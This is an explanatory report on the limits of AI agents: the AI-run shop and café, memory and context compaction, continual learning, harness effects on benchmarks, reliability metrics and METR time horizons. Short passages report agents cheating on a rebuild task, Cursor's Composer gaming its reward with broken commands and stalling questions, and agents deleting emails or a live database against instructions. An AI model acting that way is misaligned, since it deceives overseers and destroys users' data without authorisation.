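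Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and the goal of making a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported in April 2026, less than two weeks after the opening, that Luna had also made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

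They were right, although reports differ on the size of the loss. Huxiu reports a loss of $62,000 in the first four months, as well as overdue rent and leave that Luna approved too readily. In September an SFGate reporter saw that the original $100,000 was down to $60,000, a loss of about $40,000 in five months. The two figures may count different costs. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes the SFGate article, adds that sales were far below the cost of running the AI.

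A loss in the first few months is poor evidence of bad planning, since many new shops lose money and Andon Labs had no similar shop with a human manager for comparison. The details of how the shop ran are better evidence. The stock was a jumble of board games, paperbacks and soap dispensers, and the reporter was the only customer on a sunny weekday afternoon. He had to order a soft drink from Luna by telephone while a clerk stood at the counter. Luna also mistook a built-in electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and kept asking staff to remove it.

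People also did much of the managing. Staff had to approve Luna's decisions, and one clerk told IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store". When Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, says the episode highlights that AI agents struggle to act without a direct prompt. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had also forgotten its own attendance policy by then. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, reports that the staff still seem fairly happy.

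Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm with Mona, an agent that uses Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Then it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, quotes an Andon Labs employee who suspects that earlier orders had dropped out of the context window. If so, some of these errors were failures of memory more than of planning. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that in November the café was still unprofitable and made fewer than ten sales on most days.

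Mona did well at jobs with a clear end, such as getting a permit. Ordering bread is simpler, but someone has to do it on time every day and take the previous day's sales into account.

### Which parts remain weak

Current systems are good at ordering steps and can work out the rules of a closed environment faster than most people. Their main weaknesses are choosing subgoals when the overall aim is vague, revising a whole approach, and deciding when to stop.

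Fable 5.2 showed the last two weaknesses even in projects it finished. 凤凰网 reports that it responded to every criticism of a research paper by adding another analysis and never cut anything, so the paper grew to 182 pages. When Mollick asked it to recreate a famously difficult literature course in an enjoyable form, its first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. It fixed each problem within minutes of his complaint but had identified none of them itself.

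An OpenAI demonstration provides some evidence of progress. The company asked two models to build a job-search website for somebody changing careers. The older model worked for more than 13 minutes and delivered a site, while the newer one, Astra, stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to move into. Huxiu sees this as a sign that the model can recognise which uncertainty would ruin the result. However, this is only a company demonstration, and a missing fact at the start of a job is easier to spot than a gradual loss of direction days into it.

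The second team's results in Mollick's experiment suggest that the difficulty lies partly in starting a review. The same model that had built the bureaucracy could largely repair it once a person told it to look at the process as a whole. A company could therefore schedule such reviews in advance and assign them to agents that have no part in the project. Someone would still have to judge the agents' advice, and Epoch AI found that models tend to prefer their own output to better work by people.

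## What is missing from their memory?

Mona, the agent that runs the Stockholm café, may have ordered the wrong amount of bread because its earlier orders had dropped out of its context window. An AI's memory can fail in other ways too. To order bread well, an agent needs general knowledge, such as the fact that bread goes stale. It also has to take account of a barista's message from a minute ago and of last week's sales. After a year in the job, it should have become better at ordering, as most managers would. Current systems handle each of these needs differently, and they are worst at improving with experience.

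### Four kinds of memory

The model's general knowledge is in its weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training. The barista's message is in the context window. A harness can keep last week's sales in a file or database, where the model can look them up. Continual learning, unlike reading stored notes, makes the model lastingly better at the job through experience after deployment.

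| Kind of memory | What it holds | How long it lasts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Knowledge and skills from training | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | Knowledge goes out of date |
| Context window | The current session | Until the session ends or outgrows the window | Space runs out, and accuracy falls as the window fills |
| Notes and retrieval | Files, databases, records of old sessions | As long as somebody keeps them | The model writes down the wrong thing, doesn't look it up, or trusts an outdated note |
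| Continual learning | Improvement gained on the job | Lasting, by definition | Mostly absent from deployed systems |

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an online essay, compares today's models to people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new long-term memories. A model's weights contain a vast amount of knowledge and its context window can hold hundreds of pages, but nothing in the context window gets stored in the weights. The model therefore loses whatever it works out during a conversation when the conversation ends.

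An obvious remedy is to train the model a little more after each job. The trouble is that a network uses the same weights for many skills, so adjusting them for a new task can ruin its performance on old ones. Researchers have known about this since 1989 and call it catastrophic forgetting, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of professional work. The paper describes learning after deployment with one formula:

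(new weights, new stored state) = update(old weights, old stored state, experience)

The stored state includes notes, saved procedures and anything else the harness keeps. All the agents in the paper's tests had frozen weights, so only their stored state could change. The paper counts changes to stored state as continual learning too, so a company that announces "continual learning" may only mean that its agents keep better notes.

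### Larger windows

Developers measure context windows in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and several leading models now accept about a million. But a model may not use everything in a large window. *Slipstream* (2026) describes "context rot", in which accuracy falls as the text gets longer even though all the relevant information is still there. It cites drops of 13.9% to 85%.

Newer models are better at finding particular items in long texts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 96.3% on a retrieval test using 512,000 to 1 million tokens of text, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But reasoning about a whole text is harder than finding an item in it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis found Astra had become worse at long-context reasoning.

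### What compaction loses

Most harnesses start compaction when a session has nearly filled the context window, and the model writes a summary of the session. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both rely on this method, and that agents then spend time and tokens rediscovering what they had already learned.

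*KVMem* (2026) gives a short argument that some loss is unavoidable. If C(H) is the summary of a history H, then because summaries leave things out, two different histories can have the same one:

C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

Suppose an invoice came to £410 in one session and £140 in another, and both summaries say only that the agent checked the invoice. If somebody later asks for the amount, even a very intelligent agent can't recover it from the summary. A longer summary reduces the risk but takes up more of the context window, and nobody knows in advance which details will matter. An agent also can't detect such errors from the summary alone, as *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out, so it won't know if a rule has been left out.

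Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured what agents' summaries leave out. In one experiment, agents had to rebuild an existing program from scratch without copying the original, using the internet or wrapping the old program in new code. The request for a summary explicitly asked for any constraints that should persist, but the first summary still omitted an average of 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a lost rule doesn't come back. The average number of rules omitted varied widely by model, from 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

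Scores hardly reflected any of this. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether the harness compacted their sessions often or rarely. They could reread their own files to see what they had built. The rules weren't in those files, but the tests checked only whether the finished program worked. Forgetting the rules doesn't explain why some agents cheated, though, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

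Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions. The summaries kept 81% of the users' instructions overall. They lost about 6% of the instructions on what to build, but 36% of those on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete from an inbox but not to act until told. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when the user's next message told it only to carry on, it deleted emails in 30 of them. The instruction survived in 25 of the summaries. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was lost (37%), so losing the instruction was probably the main cause of the deletions.

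In Wang and colleagues' wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions, compared with 81% in real coding sessions. They tested mostly open-weight models and often placed a single instruction in a long run of stitched-together conversations, which may account for much of the difference. A fairly simple fix, storing the instructions separately and attaching them to each summary, preserved more than 90% of them.

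OpenAI has moved in a similar direction with Codex, where Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next without repeatedly compressing them, and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature in September and planned to make it the default within weeks. It should prevent a good deal of accidental loss, as long as the agent detects that something is missing from its notes. Older models didn't score higher when Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file for them, but those scores would not have shown whether the agents followed the rules better.

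### The same model with two harnesses

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3, even though the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's hidden reasoning after each move and kept only a record of the moves with brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest entries. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every turn, with less and less evidence from its early moves.

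OpenAI changed two settings so the harness kept the reasoning and compacted old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. In one game where no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol now completed all six levels.

ARC Prize's two runs of Astra in September, on games that it doesn't publish, made much the same comparison. The standard harness kept only Astra's own notes, while the other, called the Provider Adapter, kept its hidden reasoning and used compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts (costs are rounded):

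| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

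With reasoning effort turned off, Astra scored 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. The latter score is 34 percentage points higher than Astra's score with the standard harness at maximum effort. Effort made little difference with the adapter but a large difference without it. This is what we would expect if a model has to reason more at each move when it can't build on its earlier conclusions.

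Astra also did better with the standard harness when reasoning was off than when it was set to low, which is odd. With reasoning off, it may have put more of its thinking into its visible notes, which this harness keeps, but ARC Prize doesn't explain the result. Preserved reasoning can't easily account for the adapter's 96.7% either, since there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve when reasoning is off. Much of that gain may come from how the adapter manages the rest of the conversation.

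The adapter also used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times faster on the combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved.

ARC Prize reports both figures because they measure different things. The standard harness allows a fair comparison because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games through that interface. The adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it.

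### What the two scores mean

One way to read these results is that software can supply the missing memory. Erasing a person's thoughts after each move would be a poor way to test their skill at puzzles. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and Codex both preserve it. Developers can use the same features, which OpenAI did not design for these games. The effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to completing every level when it used a harness from Nvidia.

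TNW itself reads the 99.9% as the score of "an assembled system", not of the model. It objects to the common comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% because the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. The model clearly matters too, since much the same features raised Sol's score only to 38.3%, though on a different set of games.

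Both readings can be right about a single game, because one is about the whole product and the other is about the model. But memory within a game is a small part of what an employee needs. ARC Prize says the standard harness's notes last for one game. Its human testers attempted about nine games in a session and could apply what they learned in earlier games to later ones. Playing a game doesn't change Astra's weights, whichever harness it uses. The harness experiments are good evidence that software can supply memory within a task, but they didn't test whether a system improves from one job to the next.

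### Learning from one job to the next

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The database has awkward conventions, such as listing electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars. An agent that learns these can answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

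A capable model might do well without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues compare each system with an identical one that starts afresh on every question:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it, and the maximum is 1, it has improved by 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so its gain is 25%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most, 25.4%, with its full history left in the context window, but only 18.2% when it kept its own notes instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history and 7.8% with notes. With Mem0, a dedicated memory system that picks out and retrieves what seems relevant, GPT-5.4 gained 20.2%, about the same as with its full history. Agents often formed a wrong belief early on and kept it even after feedback that their answers were incorrect, and keeping notes can make this worse by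 preserving the mistake.

These sequences were only tens of problems long, which favours keeping the full history. A year of office work would not fit into any current context window, so an agent doing that work will need notes even if a full history would serve it better. The newest model tested came out in April 2026, and later models may use notes better. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it reported that a permanent set of files improved the model's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it had improved Opus 4.8's.

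*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to ordinary employment. Each of its 120 tasks has five assignments for one professional role, and an agent must pass each before it can start the next. Later assignments build on earlier ones, for example by relying on a user's preferences or a lesson about which approach fails. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. When agents got feedback on a failed attempt and one chance to revise it, the typical improvement was only 5.3 percentage points. But an agent may fail because an assignment is too hard, so the 47.7% measures general ability as well as learning.

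*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies a similar test to AI research. It gives an agent a series of machine-learning projects and measures how experience from earlier projects changes where the agent starts, what it tries and how well it finally performs.

### Is continual learning the main gap?

In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made the best-known case that continual learning is "a huge bottleneck". After spending over a hundred hours building small AI tools to help produce his show, he concluded that large companies had not transformed their work with AI because it is hard to get normal humanlike labour out of a language model, not because their managers were stodgy. A model may be better than a new employee on the first day, but it loses what it has learned after each session,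 while the employee keeps improving.

TBPN Digest's *why continual learning—not raw intelligence—is the real bottleneck to AGI* (2025) summarises Patel's argument against relying on longer context windows to solve the problem. In the standard design, a model compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Going from 2 million tokens to 1 billion would mean 500 times as much text and 500², or 250,000, times as many comparisons. This is a good argument against putting a whole career into one window, but a system that searches its old sessions needs to load only the relevant parts.

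The newsletter Interconnects therefore calls Patel's problem "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". An AI given all of a writer's posts, sorted by topic and with figures on how each had performed, could easily suggest improvements without any change to its weights. Interconnects predicted better management of such information in 2026, which Codex's searchable sessions roughly match, and something that would feel like rapid adaptation in 2027. Mowshowitz's reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, adds that once he has worked out how to make an AI do a task, the problem is solved for good. For many jobs, careful set-up may matter more than continual learning.

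Patel also cites AI companies' spending as evidence for his view. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that if a humanlike learner were close, there would be little reason to train these skills in advance, because the model could learn them on the job. *What are we scaling?* (2025), a summary of the spoken version, gives his estimate that human-level learning is another 5–10 years away. The spending is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a company might expect a breakthrough in two years and still want a model that can use Excel now.

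Other leading figures disagree about how hard the problem is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026.

Notes work well when an agent has to learn facts and explicit rules, such as a supplier that closes on Mondays or a client who dislikes email, but less well for skills that people find hard to put into words. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its charts, but the model still made one that was too crowded. A junior designer would normally improve after a few months of corrections. Better software can probably fix most of what agents forget about a job, including the weakness behind GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage in 2025,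 but it is much less clear that software alone can give them better judgement.

Solving the problem could have large effects. TBPN Digest reports Patel's view that one model working as an accountant, a programmer and a researcher at once could combine everything it learned, and would in effect be a superintelligence. In a later passage on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he writes that he expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, but the next thousand would learn less because few of their clients' problems would be new.

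### Changing the weights after deployment

Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor, is probably the closest thing to continual learning in a commercial product. Cursor trains Composer on people's interactions with it and produces an updated version every five hours. daily.dev reports that users kept 2.28% more of its edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Composer also learned to cheat, sometimes by issuing broken commands to avoid a penalty or by asking unnecessary questions to put off an edit that might count against it.

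Composer improves from experience, but in a limited sense. Cursor trains one shared model for everybody, so a customer's copy doesn't gradually learn that customer's code. Cursor also chooses the data and rewards and runs the training.

Researchers are working on more direct methods. NEC Labs America's *Updating What AI Knows Without Breaking What It Already Knows* (2026) presents a technique that stayed accurate through 1,000 changes to a model's knowledge without harming its general reasoning. This is useful for keeping a model up to date, but correcting facts isn't the same as learning a trade. SnipVote's *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of them within hours on a single graphics chip. Its accuracy on unseen problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, while smaller models' edits to their own weights damaged them.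 NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) reports that Ying Wang and others at New York University have developed a model for robots that adapts while it plans, for example when an object is lighter than expected.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants to start from a different design. He and Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always need updating. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

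As of early December 2026, no company appears to have released a general-purpose model that updates its own weights from a customer's work and does the next job better as a result. movez says in *Build self-improving agent system with Fable 5 in 14 steps*, a guide for people who build agents, that no publicly available model does this in production, and no product launched since seems to have changed that. Douglas's prediction has less than a month left to come true. An agent that relies on good notes and searchable sessions still starts each job with the same weights it had on its first day, though his supporters might say that these tools already count as a satisfying solution.

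## How reliable are they, and how does that limit the length of a task?

An agent's performance on the same job often varies between attempts, even though it starts each one with the same weights. An airline's agent might approve a refund on Monday and refuse an identical request on Tuesday.

A success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. Suppose two agents each complete 60% of their tasks. The first always succeeds at the same 60 out of 100 tasks and always fails at the other 40, so its employer can learn which ones to give to people. The second has a 60% chance of succeeding at each task, so its employer can't safely leave any of them to it.

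### What reliability consists of

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate average success from four other properties, which they took from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people:

- consistency, or getting the same result when the agent repeats a task
- robustness to changes that shouldn't matter, such as a reworded request or a tool that briefly stops working
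- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence indicates when it will fail
- safety, which here means only how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that does

The Princeton team used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant, many of which require web browsing. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the team kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

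Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the results:

| Property | What the score means | Range across the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | Share of attempts that succeed | 17–80% |
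| Consistency of outcome | 1 if all attempts at a task end the same way, 0 if they split evenly | 0.55–0.87 |
| Robustness to rewording | Success after rewording divided by success before, up to 1 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Calibration | 1 if stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Discrimination | Chance that a success got a higher confidence rating than a failure; 0.5 is no better than guessing | 0.54–0.75 |
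| Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |

The consistency score for one task comes from a short formula:

consistency = (2 × share of attempts that succeed − 1)²

Five successes or five failures score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. An average of 0.85, typical of the more accurate agents, therefore means mixed results on roughly 16–23% of tasks. The least accurate agent scored 0.80, mostly because it failed at the same tasks every time, so consistency is only worth having along with success. (Readers may come across a lower range, 30–75%, which appears in *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan. An error in the original formula gave every mixed result a zero, and the team has since corrected it.)

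Agents coped well with broken tools but less well with reworded instructions, the opposite of what one might expect from software. The agent that scored 0.76 lost about a quarter of its successes when the team reworded the instructions. Rewording lowered performance more on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead to an entirely different web search, than in the airline simulation, where only a few actions are possible.

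For safety, the team multiplies two numbers:

risk = chance of breaking a rule × average severity when it does

One leading agent broke a rule in 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53 on a scale where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. Multiplying the two gives a risk of about 0.03. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average score.

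The main finding is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. One agent with a 28% success rate had an overall reliability score of 0.76, while the most accurate agent, with an 80% success rate, scored only 0.85. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a problem in more ways.

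Some lag is to be expected because the team designed its measures so that better accuracy wouldn't automatically raise them. The tests also used only one harness per benchmark and GPT-4o to judge safety. They don't cover GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models, so the exact scores may be out of date. Still, progress was slow across three companies and about two years of releases.

### False statements and overconfidence

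A false statement does the most damage when nothing marks it as doubtful. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay him damages. Had the chatbot indicated any doubt, he could have checked before buying a full-price ticket. In an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, cited by Rabanser and colleagues, the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including invented facts and the work of checking for them.

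An agent's confidence reports need both calibration and discrimination to be useful. If an agent succeeds at 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone find the 30% that went wrong. An agent with good discrimination reports lower confidence on its failures than on its successes. Its employer could then accept the confident answers and have a person check the others.

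Calibration has improved a good deal, especially in Claude models, and Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. But in the airline simulation all the agents were overconfident, and most agents' confidence ratings were no better than chance at identifying failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Across both benchmarks, the most accurate agent had a discrimination score of 0.54, so its confidence ratings gave almost no indication of which answers to check.

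The team got these ratings by asking the agents. Researchers have more sophisticated methods, such as inspecting a model's internal activity, which might detect errors that the model doesn't report. Most customers can't use these methods because companies don't give them access to the model's internals.

Scoring methods may encourage overconfidence. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 10% chance of being right does better by guessing. If the test also deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer, that guess would lose 0.125 points on average (0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.25).

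Newer models still make confident mistakes. In Epoch AI's tests, Astra mistook the effects of its own setup for a key finding. This single case doesn't show how often such errors happen, but the error is troublesome because the report looked like a normal result.

### How small errors add up

Even a low error rate becomes a problem when a job has many steps. If the steps are independent and one failure ruins the job, then

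chance of finishing = (chance of success per step)^(number of steps)

For 100 steps at 99% each, this gives 0.99^100, or about 37%. The last column below shows how many steps an agent can take before its chance of finishing falls to one half:

| Success per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Steps at which the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
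| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Cutting an agent's error rate by a factor of ten lets it complete jobs ten times longer. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% reliability would look trivial on most benchmarks, but it could extend what an agent can handle from an hour's work to a full day's.

Real agents don't fit this formula well, mainly because they can correct themselves. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them. Its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Self-correction suits programming because a failed test points to the mistake.

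Self-correction only works if the agent notices the mistake and can undo it. The weak discrimination scores suggest that agents often don't notice their mistakes, at least when no test reveals them. Some mistakes also can't be undone. For example, a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database against its instructions, and no later step could have made the task a success.

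One mistake can also make others more likely, as when Opus 4.7 carried a wrong theory of a puzzle game from one level to the next. Although this clustering harms the affected job, it can increase the share of jobs an agent finishes at a given error rate. If an agent makes all its mistakes in a tenth of its jobs, it finishes the other nine-tenths, even if its error rate over all steps is 1%. Calculating how long a job an agent can handle therefore requires knowing how its errors are distributed, as well as its error rate per step.

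### METR's time horizon

METR avoids the problem by measuring how success changes with the length of whole tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it arrives at a time horizon:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task as fast as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times.
2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the agent's chance of success from the human time.
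4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

With p for the chance of success, t for the human time and h for the 50% horizon, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k × log₂(h / t)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%. Each time the task's length halves, the right side grows by k, so success becomes more likely.

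A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes people, not how long an agent can run without help. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, much like new recruits, so the figure doesn't mean that the agent can replace an experienced employee for 12 hours. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Each must also be a coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

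In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours at a 50% success rate, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They used new, harder tasks because METR considered its previous set unreliable above 16 hours. The new tasks all have checkable answers, and the models did worse on METR's judgement tasks.

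The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated it at 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The new figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, implies much faster progress than the long-run trend, but it is longer than January's shortest estimate, so it gives no sign of a further speed-up. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ.

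### From 50% to 80%

Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. Huxiu reported in September that Astra can work on its own for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. These figures appear to be time horizons, which measure how long the tasks Astra can complete would take a person.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for such declines in 2025. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance with a half-life equal to the 50% horizon:

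p = 0.5^(t / h)

With a half-life of 12 hours, the success rate should be 80% for tasks of about 3.9 hours (12 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), but the reported figure is 70 minutes, less than a third of that.

A constant failure rate therefore describes Astra poorly, most likely because failures are not spread evenly over tasks. If an agent always fails a particular fifth of the tasks that take people about an hour, its success rate on such tasks can't exceed 80%, however good it is at the others. But it might still finish many tasks that take people 20 hours.

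Results from repeated attempts at the same task support this explanation. METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined METR's data on 26 models and 228 tasks and found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. The expected figure would be about 60% if the time a task takes a human determined the chance of success and each attempt were independent.

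This limits how much retrying helps. Five independent attempts with a 50% chance each would succeed at least once 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5). But GPT-5 always failed at about a third of those tasks, so retrying could never get it beyond the other two-thirds. An employer would do better to find out which tasks it always fails and give them to somebody else.

### Why there is no 99% figure

Anyone can extend the logistic curve beyond 80%. Astra's two reported figures determine its slope:

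k = ln 4 / log₂(720 minutes / 70 minutes) ≈ 0.412

To get from 50% to 99%, the task has to halve in length ln 99 / 0.412 ≈ 11.15 times, and 12 hours halved that often is about 20 seconds. Ord's model gives a very different answer:

| Success rate | Logistic curve through both reported figures | Constant failure rate with a 12-hour half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 3.9 hours |
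| 99% | about 20 seconds | about 10 minutes |

The 20-second figure is extrapolated from a formula, far from the two points used to fit it, and nobody has measured it. METR declines to report a horizon at 99% reliability. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and short tasks are hard to design and to time reliably on people. The result would also depend heavily on faults in the tests, because one broken task in a hundred would account for all the failures a 99% standard allows.

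Even the 80% figure depends partly on the formula. METR (2026) explained in January that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so its upper and lower ends can't move independently. If a model improves only at very long tasks, the whole curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it hasn't become worse at any task. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, likewise treats the curve as a convenient summary, not an account of how a model's reasoning breaks down.

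High success rates still matter. In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop being a concern, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track for that. If current reliability scores kept rising in a straight line, they would reach 100% in about three years. The team rejects this projection because it expects each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the last, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take as much work as going from 90% to 99%. Although this is only an expectation, it is more believable than a straight-line rise to 100%.

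### How solid are the horizons?

Nguyen and Fithian's main criticism is that equal jumps on METR's chart don't always represent equal progress. They estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared this with how long it takes people. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

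This affects estimates of past progress more than the current figures. The models most affected had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest models Nguyen and Fithian got nearly the same results as METR. They don't dispute the exponential trend, but they warn that nobody knows whether human time will remain a good guide to difficulty for tasks longer than those tested so far. Their finding is also another reason to distrust the 20-second figure, because the curve has to pass through the entire range from 30 minutes down to 2 minutes to reach it.

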